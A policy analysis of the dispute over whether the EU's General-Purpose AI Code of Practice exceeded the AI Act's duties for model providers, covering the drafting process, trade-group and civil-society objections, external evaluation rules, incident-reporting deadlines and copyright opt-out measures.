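# The dispute over whether the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice went beyond the AI Act

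## What the AI Act requires of model providers and how the Code was written

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It sets duties for providers, the companies that place general-purpose AI (GPAI) models on the EU market. These models can perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and other firms build them into their own products. The Act also provides for a voluntary code of practice showing how to meet those duties. A group of independent experts wrote one, the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the Code), between late 2024 and July 2025. Technology trade groups said the drafts added obligations that the Act does not contain. The experts held that they had only spelled out the law, while many civil-society groups and legislators thought they had fallen short of it.

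Judging whether the Code went beyond the Act requires reading the Act, which says little on this subject, and understanding the Code's legal force, which is weaker than some commentators have assumed.

### The duties in Articles 53 and 55

Article 53, in the official text that the Council of the EU issued in 2024, places four main duties on all GPAI providers. A provider must keep technical documentation on how it trained and tested its model and what its evaluations found. National authorities and the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises GPAI providers, can ask for this documentation. The provider must prepare separate documentation for downstream providers, the companies that build the model into their own AI systems, so that they understand what the model can and cannot do. Annexes to the Act list the minimum contents of both sets of documentation. The provider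 must also have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the content it used for training, following a template from the AI Office.

Article 4(3) of Directive (EU) 2019/790 lets copyright holders reserve their works against text and data mining, the automated analysis of large bodies of material. Under the AI Act, a provider's copyright policy must in particular identify and comply with these reservations, "including through state-of-the-art technologies", but the Act does not specify which technologies to use.

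A provider is exempt from both documentation duties if it releases its model under a free and open-source licence and makes the weights (the numerical values learned in training), architecture and usage information public. The copyright policy and the training summary are still required, and the exemption does not cover models with systemic risk.

Article 55 covers that last class. The Act presumes that a model has the "high impact capabilities" that put it there if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold, and a provider above it can argue that its model, exceptionally, presents no systemic risk. The Act's wide definition of systemic risk, which the website EU Artificial Intelligence Act attaches to its copy of *Article 55*, includes foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public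 security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, provided that the risk is specific to the most capable models and can spread at scale through the products built on them.

Providers of these models have four further duties:

- They must evaluate the model using standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art. This includes adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave.
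- They must assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level, whether these stem from the model's development, its release or its use.
- They must track and document serious incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay", along with possible corrective measures.
- They must ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure.

The paragraph of Article 55 that creates these duties is about 140 words long. It does not specify what an adequate evaluation looks like, which risks a provider must examine, or whether the provider may do all the testing itself. The last question became one of the most disputed points in the drafts of the Code. Article 55 also sets no numerical deadline for reporting incidents. By contrast, Article 73, which covers the separate category of high-risk AI systems, requires reports within 15 days in general, within ten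 after a death, and within two for certain other grave cases.

One can read that silence as a limit, since the co-legislators (the European Parliament and the Council of the EU, which together adopted the Act) evidently set deadlines when they wanted them. One can also read it as leaving the matter to the code's drafters, and Article 56 favours this second reading to some extent.

In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended many parts of the Act but not Articles 53 and 55, against which the Code is judged. The European Commission's *Article 53*, a consolidated text as of 27 July 2026, has the same duties in the same words as the 2024 version.

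### What a code must contain

Under Article 56, the AI Office and the AI Board, a body of Member State representatives, must aim for codes that cover "at least" the duties in Articles 53 and 55. The article lists four topics that a code should cover: how providers keep their documentation up to date, how detailed the training summary must be, what types of systemic risk exist and where they come from, and what measures and procedures providers use to assess and manage those risks. The measures for managing risks must be proportionate and take account of the risks' severity and probability.

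The article also says that codes should state their objectives and contain "commitments or measures, including key performance indicators as appropriate". The indicators are used to check whether a signatory has done what it promised. Signatories should report regularly to the AI Office on what they have done and the results. Indicators and reporting commitments must reflect differences in "size and capacity" between participants, so a small developer need not report in the same way as a very large one.

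The co-legislators asked for a code with concrete measures, reporting and indicators, so a code does not overreach merely because it contains details that Articles 53 and 55 lack. The words "at least" also set a minimum for what a code must cover and no explicit maximum. There is an implicit limit, however, because the Act lets providers use a code to demonstrate compliance only with the duties in Articles 53 and 55. A commitment that served neither article would not help a provider do that. A disputed measure should therefore be judged by whether it is a reasonable way of carrying out one of those duties.

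### What signing the Code does

Signing the code is voluntary. The AI Office "may invite" providers to adhere to a code, and those without systemic-risk models may limit themselves to the part on Article 53. Providers that sign may rely on the code to show that they meet their duties until a harmonised standard is published. Providers that don't sign have the same duties but must show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance".

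Harmonised standards have a stronger legal effect than a code of practice. European standardisation bodies write these technical rules at the Commission's request. A company that follows one gains a presumption of conformity, which means the authorities must start by assuming that it meets its duties to the extent that the standard covers them. Adherence to a code is only evidence of compliance, which the Commission can weigh and in principle find insufficient.

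Commentators have blurred this distinction. *An introduction to Codes of Practice for the AI Act*, an early explainer from the EU Artificial Intelligence Act website, said that compliance with the codes would serve as a "presumption of conformity" until standards arrived. *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, a commentary on the first draft from the Washington think tank CSIS, was more careful, predicting that an approved code would have "similar effects" to the presumption while noting that in law only harmonised standards can provide one. The co-legislators have since largely settled the question in Recital 41 of the Digital Omnibus, which says that the codes have "limited legal effect" and "do not grant a presumption of conformity". Recitals, the numbered paragraphs in a law's preamble, guide its interpretation but create no duties.

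Commission approval would have given the code a higher status. The 2024 text allowed the Commission to approve a code by implementing act, a binding measure for putting a law into effect, and so give it "a general validity within the Union". In *The European Union's AI code of practice*, a briefing for members of the European Parliament, Marcelin and Apraxine (2025) explain that a committee of Member State experts could have rejected such a measure by qualified majority. The Act never defined "general validity", but it most likely meant that the code would have counted throughout the Union, for signatories and non-signatories alike, with the authority of a formal Commission act. Even an approved code would not have created a presumption of conformity.

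The power also made Articles 53 and 55 ambiguous. They refer to providers who do not adhere to an "approved" code, which could mean one that had gone through this procedure or one that the AI Office and the Board had only assessed as adequate. In July 2026 the co-legislators deleted the power. According to the same recital, providers should be able to rely on a code once it has passed the adequacy assessment.

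Article 56 of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act, as amended, still contains a different power. If no code was ready by 2 August 2025, or if the AI Office found the code inadequate, the Commission could impose common rules. Providers who disliked a draft therefore had to consider that they might face compulsory rules if it failed.

In its questions and answers on the Code, the European Commission rejects the charge of overreach on the grounds that the Code is voluntary. It says the Code "does not impose obligations" and serves as guidance on existing ones. This is legally correct, but it does not fully answer the complaint, because the Commission also promises signatories a streamlined process, with enforcement focused on whether they keep to the Code. If signing is the easy way to show compliance and every alternative means building a case from scratch, the Code's contents matter a good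 deal even to a company that is free to refuse it.

### How the Code was written

Most EU product-safety laws leave this kind of detail to harmonised standards. According to CSIS, the co-legislators chose a code for GPAI models instead because the field of AI safety was too young to have settled practices, and because the duties were to apply twelve months after the Act entered into force, much sooner than the standards bodies could deliver. The Act allowed nine months for the code, so it was due by 2 May 2025.

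The AI Office at first leaned towards drafting the Code in private, according to CSIS, and opened the process after public and political pressure. At the end of July 2024 it called for participants and launched a consultation, which ran until 18 September. About 1,000 people attended the first plenary on 30 September. Individual experts and academics made up more than two-thirds of them, industry 21 percent and model providers 4 percent.

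To draft the Code, the AI Office appointed thirteen independent experts as chairs and vice-chairs (the Chairs) of four working groups. One group covered transparency and copyright, and the other three covered the identification and assessment of systemic risk, its technical mitigation, and its governance within companies. According to the draft text in Digital Watch's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the AI Office chose the Chairs for their expertise and independence, including the absence of financial interests, and for gender and geographic diversity. Several worked in the United States, Canada or the United Kingdom. Alexander Peukert co-chaired the work on the copyright rules, and Goethe University Frankfurt's *List of meetings held by Professor Peukert* records the meetings he held in that role. Article 56 mentions independent experts only among those who "may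 support the process", so the AI Office itself chose to have them draft the Code.

Besides taking part in the working groups, providers met the Chairs in dedicated workshops, a channel that other participants lacked. CSIS predicted early on that the real exchanges would happen there, because so few providers sat in the plenary. The Act offers some support for the arrangement. Under it, providers may be invited "to participate in the drawing-up" of codes, whereas civil society, academia and other industry may "support" it. All plenary participants were to receive the workshop minutes, and by the third draft the Chairs planned extra workshops for civil-society organisations and downstream companies.

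The first draft appeared on 14 November 2024, with comments due by 28 November. It left many questions open and had no performance indicators. The Chairs received 354 written submissions on it and had three weeks to consider them before the second draft came out on 19 December. Participants had until 15 January 2025 to comment on the second draft, a longer period but one that included Christmas and New Year, and they sent 336 submissions. In its announcement, *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024), the European Commission said the draft gave preliminary examples of performance indicators and tried to mark clearly which obligations came from the Act. The pace of the drafting also drew complaints.

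The third draft was due in the week of 17 February but came out on 11 March, with comments open until 30 March. According to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025), it had two commitments for all providers, on transparency and copyright, and 16 on safety and security for providers of systemic-risk models. The Commission still expected a final text in May. It received the finished Code on 10 July, about ten weeks after the legal deadline of 2 May and a little over three weeks before the duties began to apply on 2 August.

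By then the Commission counted more than 1,600 written submissions and 40 workshops. Its press release on the final text, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025), puts the number of stakeholders who took part at over 1,000, while the Commission's questions and answers put it at over 1,400.

The final Code has three chapters. The Transparency chapter covers the two documentation duties in Article 53, and the Copyright chapter covers the copyright policy required by the same article, so both concern all GPAI providers. The Safety and Security chapter covers Article 55 and concerns only the few companies with systemic-risk models. The Code leaves out the training summary, even though Article 56 lists the summary's level of detail among the topics for a code. The AI Office drew up a template for the summary separately, and providers must follow it whether or not they sign the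 Code, because Article 53 itself refers to it.

The Code's three chapters contain twelve commitments, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission and AI Board determined General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice*, a third fewer than in the March draft. Each commitment can contain several measures, and Marcelin and Apraxine count 40 measures in total, so the number of commitments is a poor guide to the burden. The Commission and the Board found the Code adequate on 1 August 2025, one day before the duties took effect.

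## The case that the drafts went too far, and the replies

The charge of overreach came mainly from trade associations. CCIA Europe is the European arm of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, an American technology trade group, and DOT Europe is a lobby group for internet companies. In a statement both signed in spring 2025, they said they represented companies of every size, from AI model developers to the firms that deploy the models. DigitalEurope is broader and counts more than 45,000 businesses among its members, including large corporations and national trade associations.

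### The trade groups' case

CCIA Europe argued the point at greatest length. It issued a press release, *EU’s GPAI Code* (2024), on 19 December 2024, the day the second draft appeared. It said the drafters had revived ideas that the co-legislators had "explicitly rejected" while negotiating the Act, such as mandatory third-party assessment and different treatment for smaller and larger developers. It warned that if nobody stepped in, the Code could become an "undemocratic vehicle" for overturning the legislative process.

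The underlying worry is serious. If appointed experts revived a proposal in the code after it had failed in the negotiations, companies would face a demand that elected legislators had rejected.

CCIA's press release cited no negotiating documents for either of its examples, though. Article 56 itself adjusts reporting to a provider's size and capacity, so the co-legislators can't have rejected treating providers differently altogether. Third-party assessment is a better example, because Article 55 doesn't mention it. But even if the co-legislators declined to make it compulsory for everyone, they may not have wanted to keep it out of a voluntary code.

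CCIA also said that the process was rushed. It complained that stakeholders had "only 10 days" to review the first draft, and that nobody could tell how the drafters had dealt with hundreds of responses in two weeks. Both periods were somewhat longer, but the complaint is largely fair, and the Chairs more or less conceded it. In their opening statement to the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, they cited the "short timeframe" and warned that where a passage had not changed, they might not have got to it yet. They were still describing the text as work in progress, so the second draft is also weaker evidence of what they had decided.

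By the third draft, CCIA's list had grown. In the Disruptive Competition Project's *How to Finalise the GPAI Code*, a post on CCIA's policy blog, it argued that comparing one draft with another was beside the point, because the only relevant benchmark was the Act. Measured that way, the draft still contained "entirely new measures that have no legal basis". The examples included:

- a new definition of open source;
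- protocols for rights reservations that copyright holders could impose without involving AI developers;
- requirements for the development phase of models, many of which would never reach the market;
- detailed instructions on how to set up evaluation teams;
- external assessments, once again.

"No legal basis" is an awkward test for a voluntary text. The objection is stronger as a claim that a measure goes beyond what a provider could reasonably need to do to comply with Article 53 or 55. By that standard, some of the examples look weaker than others. For instance, Article 55 expressly covers risks that stem from a model's development, so CCIA's complaint about the development phase can only be about how far the measures go.

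The post also objected to the draft's vagueness. CCIA wrote that companies could not judge the Code until they had seen the Commission's guidelines on who counts as a provider and its template for the training summary. It also said companies could not reasonably assess a risk as loosely defined as "harmful manipulation" by looking at the model alone.

CCIA's most practical argument concerned incentives. If the Code requires more than Articles 53 and 55 do, a company that signs takes on work that a competitor with a comparable model can avoid by not signing, and gains only an easier way of proving compliance. Too much extra work would give providers reason not to sign, and the Code would fail as a compliance tool if they refused to use it. This gave the trade groups some leverage over the drafters. CCIA had already warned in December that developers' adherence was "seriously at risk" without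 major improvements.

DOT Europe's criticism was milder. Kroet's *Industry flags 'serious concerns' with latest draft of EU AI code* quotes the group's policy director, Elias Papadopoulos, as saying that the third draft "has been somewhat improved". He still objected that the draft required third-party risk assessment before and after deployment, which he said the Act did not.

CCIA Europe and DOT Europe then joined eight other associations in *Putting Simplification into Action*, a statement from spring 2025. The ten groups welcomed the idea of a code but wrote that the latest draft's requirements included some that were "unnecessarily complex, burdensome, and beyond the scope of the AI Act". Burden and scope are separate complaints, since a tiresome reporting procedure can still be a fair way of carrying out Article 55. Of their examples, the groups specifically described only "some copyright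 measures" as outside the Act's scope.

In April, fifteen associations, most of them national, including Germany's Bitkom and France's Numeum, had sent a separate letter, *A Code of Practice that works for Europe* (2025). They called the third draft encouraging but "still insufficient". They mainly objected to heavy reporting requirements and to legal uncertainty for companies that modify other firms' models, but did not identify any particular measure as exceeding the Act.

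DigitalEurope signed neither text. Its June paper, *Digital simplification package* (2025), proposes changes to the Act and does not discuss the Code. DigitalEurope wanted a company that adapts someone else's model to count as a provider only if substantial changes produce a new general-purpose model. It also wanted models already on the market to be exempt from most GPAI duties, though not those on copyright and the training summary, until their providers changed them significantly. The paper is no evidence that DigitalEurope shared CCIA's view of the drafts, because a group can want the Act to be less demanding without thinking that the Code went beyond it.

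### How the drafters and the Commission defended the Code

The Chairs did not answer the trade groups directly in their opening statements to the second and third drafts, nor did the Chairs of the safety groups in their July 2025 statement. In both drafts, the Chairs said instead that the Act had been their main guide to what fell within the Code's scope. They also required each measure to be proportionate, meaning suitable for its purpose, necessary to achieve it, and not excessively burdensome. The AI Office gave them legal advice during the drafting.

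The third draft, in the copy at Digital Watch, ties the Code's objectives to specific provisions of the AI Act. The objective on documentation cites Article 53(1)(a) and (b), the one on copyright and training data cites Article 53(1)(c) and (d), and the one on systemic risk cites Article 55(1). Under the draft, signatories make the commitments on documentation and copyright "in order to fulfil" the relevant duties in Article 53.

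The final text of the copyright commitment says that signatories act "in order to demonstrate compliance" with the duty (as reproduced by Zacherl, 2025, in *Code of Practice*, an unofficial website run by one of the vice-chairs). This is a weaker legal claim than the March wording, which a reader could take to mean that Article 53 requires each of the measures. The July wording presents them as a way to prove that a provider has met the duty.

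The Code's commitments for models with systemic risk vary in how closely they follow the Act. Two commitments in the final Code, to report serious incidents "without undue delay" and to give models and their physical infrastructure adequate cybersecurity, follow Article 55 almost word for word. Article 55 doesn't mention others, such as the commitments to write a Safety and Security Framework, which sets out how a company manages systemic risks, and to allocate responsibility for those risks among staff. These rest on the general duty to assess and mitigate systemic risk, and on Article 56, which calls for measures and procedures for doing so. The Chairs also cite Recitals 114 and 115 for the principle that providers should act throughout a model's life.

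So the drafters could name a duty that each commitment served, but the trade groups were mostly disputing whether those duties required so much. The Chairs have to answer that with the proportionality test, and in their general statements they do not apply it to the measures that CCIA attacked.

The Chairs' July statement shows that they saw limits to what they could write. They mentioned "challenging legal constraints" and asked the AI Office to set up a channel for whistleblowers because existing law left gaps. The second draft had a separate commitment on whistleblower protection, which is not in the final Code. The Chairs also said they had written the safety chapter on the assumption that only about 5 to 15 companies would fall under it. They warned that the Act's computing threshold might capture hundreds of models within a few years. If it does, measures designed for the largest developers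 will reach companies the Chairs did not have in mind, which gives some support to the trade groups' concern about burdens.

The European Commission made a bolder claim than the Chairs. It says in its questions and answers that the Code helps providers meet existing obligations "without creating new ones, extending existing ones, or imposing additional burdens". The Commission asserts this without going through the Code's measures, which determine whether it is true.

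Some outside commentators offered a fuller defence. CSIS's *Talks on the EU AI Act Code of Practice* describes the Act as setting only "very high-level provisions" and delegating the details to the Code. If so, adding measures was the drafters' job. Caroli, in *EU Rules for General Purpose AI Model Developers Are Ready*, argued in July 2025 that the rules reflect what many companies already do. This mainly answers the complaint about burdens, but it also bears somewhat on scope, because Article 55 requires evaluations that reflect the state of the art, and leading companies' practices are evidence of what the state of the art is.

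The Commission's own guidance weakens its other defence, that the Code is voluntary. In its general FAQ on signing the Code, the European Commission (2025) says it expects providers that don't sign to report their measures to the AI Office and explain how these ensure compliance, "for instance by carrying out a gap analysis" against the Code. These providers may also face more requests for information and for access to their models, because the AI Office will know less about what they are doing. A company that rejected a measure as going beyond the Act could therefore have to explain to the regulator why it hasn't adopted it, so the Code can become the standard even for companies that don't sign.

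But this also weakens CCIA's argument about incentives. If the AI Office compares non-signatories with the Code and questions them more often, staying out has drawbacks too. The extra measures put signatories at a disadvantage if they affect only signatories, but that disadvantage shrinks if they affect the whole market. CCIA can still make the more modest claim that excessive measures would raise costs for both groups by different amounts. The difference depends on how readily the AI Office accepts a good alternative from a company that has not signed.

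### The complaint that the drafts fell short

Some civil-society groups defended measures that the trade groups attacked. In *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), CDT Europe, the Brussels office of a digital-rights organisation, welcomed the draft's requirement for independent external assessment and wanted the drafters to keep it. The European consumer organisation BEUC accepted that the Act limited what the Code could do, but wrote in its *Feedback to third draft of the AI Act’s Code of Practice* (2025) that the law had left "ample margin" for stronger consumer protection. In *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) objected to the privileged access that they said the Commission had given a few leading American companies near the end of the drafting.

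CDT Europe, BEUC and the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP) nevertheless thought that the third draft did less than the Act required or allowed. CAIDP, which had taken part in three of the working groups, said the draft was moving "further away from the spirit of the EU AI Act". News Media Europe, which represents news publishers, told Kroet that the draft raised the question of "whether no code is better than this code". It objected that copyright law requires results, while the draft committed AI companies only to best efforts.

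The sharpest dispute was over fundamental rights. The third draft divided risks into two lists. Every signatory with a systemic-risk model had to assess the risks on the mandatory list, which covered cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of human control over a model. Risks to fundamental rights, such as discrimination and violations of privacy, were on a second list for "potential consideration". According to CDT, providers had to consider these risks if they were reasonably foreseeable, but select them for further assessment only if they were "specific to the high impact capabilities" of the most advanced models. The provider decided whether a risk met this condition.

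For each risk on the mandatory list, a provider had to define levels of severity, including one it would treat as unacceptable, but it did not have to do this for a rights risk it had not selected. External assessors would not cover that risk either, because they had to examine only the risks the provider had identified.

The drafters gave several reasons. They relied on the Act's definition of systemic risk, which covers only risks specific to high-impact capabilities. They also wrote that other rules dealt better with the optional risks, citing the Act's own rules on AI systems, the General Data Protection Regulation, the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act. The Chairs gave a more pragmatic reason in their explainer, which is quoted in *Civil society's urgent warning*, an open letter to the Commission. They wanted to make compliance "as easy as possible" by using a kind of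 safety framework that many companies already had.

CDT disputed both legal points. Recital 110 lists bias, discrimination and harm to privacy among the risks of these models, and Article 55 requires providers to report serious incidents, which include breaches of EU law protecting fundamental rights. It would be odd for the legislature to require providers to report a harm they never had to assess. CDT also argued that some risks to rights grow with capability. It cited research on African-American English in which larger models understood the dialect better but could show more prejudice against it.

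CDT reviewed the other laws and found gaps in each. The Act's rules on high-risk systems don't apply if a company builds the model into a product outside the high-risk categories. The Digital Services Act requires risk assessments only from online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The Digital Markets Act applies only to designated "gatekeepers", which don't include all model providers, and it doesn't require them to assess rights risks. This is a persuasive reply to the claim that rights risks are better handled elsewhere, but it doesn't settle what "systemic risk" means, since the legislature may have left gaps.

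The open letter, signed by CDT Europe, the Ada Lovelace Institute, ARTICLE 19 and others, answered the pragmatic argument. The signatories wrote that all but one of the company frameworks the Chairs had cited made no meaningful attempt to address human rights or child sexual abuse material. They also feared that the Chairs were "under huge pressure to minimise the Code to gain maximum sign up". The trade groups' warning that companies might refuse to sign therefore looked to them like a reason the Code was getting weaker.

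On 25 March 2025, people who had negotiated the Act entered the dispute by writing to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president responsible for technology. The eight signatories included Brando Benifei, one of Parliament's lead negotiators; members or former members of Parliament from four political groups; and Carme Artigas, who had negotiated for the Council under the Spanish presidency. They said they had never intended to make it voluntary to assess risks to fundamental rights and democracy. They argued that the drafters had confused the test for deciding which models carry systemic risk with the question of which risks a provider must then assess, and that once a model met the test, the risks to be assessed needed no further narrowing.

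Like CCIA, these MEPs and their fellow negotiators accused the drafters of departing from what the legislature had decided, but in the opposite direction. Both used the word "undemocratic". Both complaints could be correct, because they concern different parts of the Code. The drafts could have asked too much on external assessment and too little on fundamental rights, so criticism from both sides doesn't show that the drafters found the right balance.

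The negotiators' letter is good evidence of what some of them meant, but a court would start from the text they adopted, which weakens their case on this point. The definition names harm to fundamental rights, but it also says that a systemic risk is one "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of GPAI models. On the negotiators' reading, that phrase has little effect once a model has been classified. The drafters' reading gives the phrase a real effect but leaves out many of the rights harms that Recital 110 lists. The most defensible position is probably an intermediate one, in which providers must assess rights risks that increase with a model's capabilities and cannot assume in advance that there are none.

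The final Code moved some way towards this. The *Safety & Security Chapter*, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, commits signatories to a structured process for identifying systemic risks. They start from the types of harm in the Act's definition, including harm to fundamental rights, with discrimination and privacy among the examples. They then decide which of the resulting risks are systemic, and the criteria still include whether a risk is specific to high-impact capabilities. The four risks on the March draft's mandatory list are still the only ones that every signatory must assess whatever this process finds. A provider therefore has to consider rights risks but may conclude that none of them is systemic. The safety Chairs also kept their reading of the Act, and in July they asked the Commission to state that the obligations apply only to risks "specific to the frontier of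 capabilities".

Benifei pointed to rights provisions that had made it into the final text, according to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general purpose AI code of practice*. But Axel Voss, another of the negotiators, posted a letter online in which the lawmakers maintained that the Code narrowed the Act. They also complained that most providers had reportedly seen the full final draft, while the Commission had not consulted Parliament on significant changes. CCIA (2025) still held that key measures went beyond the Act.

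## The disputed provisions, from the drafts to the final Code

A measure can go "beyond the Act" in three senses, and the trade groups rarely specified which they meant. It may have no basis in any article, so following it would not help a provider show compliance with the Act. It may require something the co-legislators chose to leave out or make optional. Or it may just be more specific than the broad duty it implements.

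A measure would be overreach if it had no basis in the Act or overturned a legislative choice. But Article 56 called for the drafters to provide detail, so a company that objects to the detail has to show that it is excessive.

The deadlines for reporting serious incidents mostly add detail to a duty already in the Act. Article 55 requires providers to report "without undue delay" but sets no specific deadlines. In the final Code, as Zacherl reproduces it, a signatory has two days to report after learning that its model was involved in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. Apart from the five-day limit, these match the deadlines in Article 73 for high-risk AI systems. Providers need some idea of what counts as undue delay, and the drafters apparently took most of the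 deadlines from the Act itself.

### External evaluation

The trade groups' strongest argument concerns external evaluation, in which qualified people independent of a model's provider test the model. Article 55(1)(a), as reproduced on the EU Artificial Intelligence Act website, requires evaluations "reflecting the state of the art" but does not specify who must do the testing.

Two other passages in the AI Act mention external testing. Recital 114, as reproduced on the European Commission's *Recital 114* page, states that providers should perform the necessary evaluations, including adversarial testing, "also, as appropriate, through internal or independent external testing". Section 2 of *Annex XI* requires providers of systemic-risk models to document, where applicable, their measures for "internal and/or external adversarial testing".

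Both passages treat external testing as an option. The annex is the stronger evidence because annexes, unlike recitals, are binding. A provider that tested its model only in-house could complete that part of its documentation without admitting to a breach.

Microsoft based its objection on the recital. Its German subsidiary sent comments on the second and third drafts to Germany's economy ministry in February and April 2025, according to its entry in the Bundestag's Lobbyregister, *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz* (2024). In the April filing, *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, Microsoft argued that the recital "explicitly allows providers to choose internal or external testing as appropriate". This slightly overstates the recital, because "as appropriate" leaves open who decides, and the AI Office might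 reasonably conclude that in-house testing was not enough for a particular model. Still, it is hard to derive from those words a rule that makes external testing the default.

CCIA had gone further in December 2024, saying that the co-legislators had "explicitly rejected" mandatory third-party assessment. The negotiating history supports only part of this claim. Parliament endorsed its negotiating position on 14 June 2023, according to europeansources.info. Its article on foundation models, Parliament's term for roughly what became GPAI models, gave the involvement of independent experts as one example of a suitable way to assess them. The articles of the final Act contain nothing similar, and recital 114 offers internal testing as an alternative. The co-legislators did drop the reference to independent experts, but it would not have made third-party assessment mandatory. Negotiators may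 have discussed stricter versions in their closed talks later that year, though CCIA cited none.

Sub-Measure 17.1 of the first draft called for independent experts to test systemic-risk models before deployment. Microsoft's February filing, *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*, says the second draft expected providers to give external evaluators, on request, sufficient time, engineering support and computing budgets, along with "non-restrictive" access to models. Microsoft replied that companies were only beginning to work out how to give selected assessors access, and that they gave it under strict security and confidentiality conditions.

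Commitment II.11 of the third draft, as published on Digital Watch, would have committed signatories to obtaining "independent external systemic risk assessments, including model evaluations" before placing a model on the market, unless the model "can be deemed sufficiently safe". After release, they would facilitate further "exploratory" assessments by outsiders.

The final Code has no separate commitment on the subject. Appendix 3.5 covers evaluation before release, and Measure 3.5 covers access after release. Outside experts also have a narrower task before release. They now have to conduct model evaluations, whereas the March commitment had them assess systemic risk, which also involves estimating how likely and how severe the harm would be.

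#### The two exceptions

Under Appendix 3.5, a signatory does not need external evaluators for a given risk if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference model must either have been on the market before the Code was published, or have completed the Code's full risk assessment and had its report received by the AI Office. The signatory must also know the reference model well and have no other reason to think that model's risks are unacceptable. The Code assumes that signatories know their own models well enough.

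The signatory then compares the two models. It must not foresee any materially different way for the risk to arise with the new model. The new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences and minor gains that don't materially raise the risk. The signatory must also know of no other difference that would make the new model materially riskier.

The exception mostly applies to smaller or lightly updated models, while a provider's most capable new model will usually need outside testing. But models from before July 2025 can serve as references without having gone through the Code's process, so a provider could use the exception for a model even if no outsider had evaluated its predecessors.

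Under the other exception, a signatory may proceed without external evaluators if it searched for them early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, promptly notified those it identified, and still could not appoint qualified ones. It must take the added uncertainty into account when deciding whether the model's risks are acceptable, and it must justify the omission in its report to the AI Office. This exception partly answers Microsoft's point that few people are qualified to assess these risks, but it also gives the AI Office the awkward task of judging whether a company made a genuine effort to find evaluators.

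With these exceptions, the final text is fairly close to Microsoft's position. In April, Microsoft wanted the Code to encourage external assessment before release if the model posed additional risks compared with existing ones, the provider lacked sufficient internal expertise, and it could find qualified assessors. The Code's exceptions roughly correspond to the conditions on additional risk and the availability of assessors. But the Code requires external evaluation where Microsoft would only have encouraged it, and even a company with an excellent safety team has to bring in outsiders.

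The drafters did let providers rely on internal expertise for cybersecurity. Appendix 4.5 calls for independent external validation of security measures only "if internal expertise is inadequate". The case for treating model evaluation differently is probably that a provider has a commercial interest in finding its own model safe, however skilled its evaluators are.

#### Access after release

Measure 3.5 requires signatories to give "an adequate number" of independent evaluators free access to a model once it is on the market. This covers the most capable version on sale, its chains of thought (the reasoning text that some models produce before answering) and the version with the fewest safety mitigations. Similarly safe models are exempt here too, but there is no exemption for signatories that look for evaluators and fail to find them.

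Signatories must publish suitable criteria for choosing evaluators. They may not train models on the test material without the evaluators' permission, and they may not retaliate against evaluators who follow rules on matters such as user data and public safety. They can normally delay publication of the findings by no more than 30 business days.

Recital 114 mentions post-market monitoring as one way to manage systemic risk, so the measure has some support in the Act. But neither the recital nor Article 55 mentions giving outsiders a version with few or no safeguards. Microsoft had wanted the Code to recognise less demanding routes, such as external research and bug bounties (rewards for people who report flaws).

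External evaluation clearly has a basis in the Act, since it is one way to carry out the evaluations that Article 55 requires. But the Code does more than add detail, because it makes a rule of something the co-legislators left optional. The trade groups were right that the Act does not require external evaluation for every new systemic-risk model outside the Code's exceptions. A provider that has not signed the Code could cite recital 114 and Annex XI to defend good in-house testing, while a signatory has largely given up that argument.

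Once the text was final, CCIA put more weight on the separate question of whether the measure is proportionate. CCIA Europe's *AI Act* (2025), a statement issued on 10 July, the same day as the final Code, gives external evaluations as an example of safety measures that "remain overly prescriptive and disproportionate".

### Copyright

CCIA's sharpest criticism that day was of the copyright chapter, which it said "has worsened, with new disproportionate measures outside the Act's remit". It named the rules on search engines, the handling of complaints and the "vague processes" for agreeing on new ways to opt out. All three subjects were already in the March draft, but the drafters had changed the wording of each by July.

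The most common way for copyright holders to opt out of text and data mining is robots.txt, a file that lists which pages of a website automated crawlers should not access. Both versions of the Code commit signatories to obeying it, and both also cover other machine-readable protocols, such as metadata attached to a particular file or web location.

The March draft would have committed signatories to make "best efforts" to identify and comply with these other protocols. The July text drops "best efforts" and commits them to do both. It also tightens the conditions that a protocol must meet. Either an international or European standards body must have adopted it, or it must be state of the art, technically implementable, widely adopted by copyright holders and "generally agreed" through EU-level discussions that involve AI providers. The March draft already required providers' involvement,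 which is hard to reconcile with CCIA's complaint that copyright holders could impose protocols without them.

CCIA's complaint about vagueness was reasonable, since the Code does not specify who decides when a protocol is generally agreed. But the Code does not go beyond the Act by asking providers to honour more than robots.txt. Article 53(1)(c) itself mentions "state-of-the-art technologies" for respecting reservations, and Directive (EU) 2019/790 accepts any reservation made in an "appropriate manner", so a provider that obeyed only robots.txt could miss valid reservations. If anything, the Code is narrower than the law here, and it leaves copyright holders free to reserve their rights in other ways.

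CCIA had a stronger case on complaint handling. The March draft already included a point of contact for copyright holders and a channel for complaints, and it let signatories refuse complaints that were manifestly unfounded or excessive. The final text, as Zacherl reproduces it, adds that signatories must handle complaints carefully, fairly and reasonably quickly. They can still set aside a complaint that is clearly baseless, or one that repeats what the same copyright holder has already had answered.

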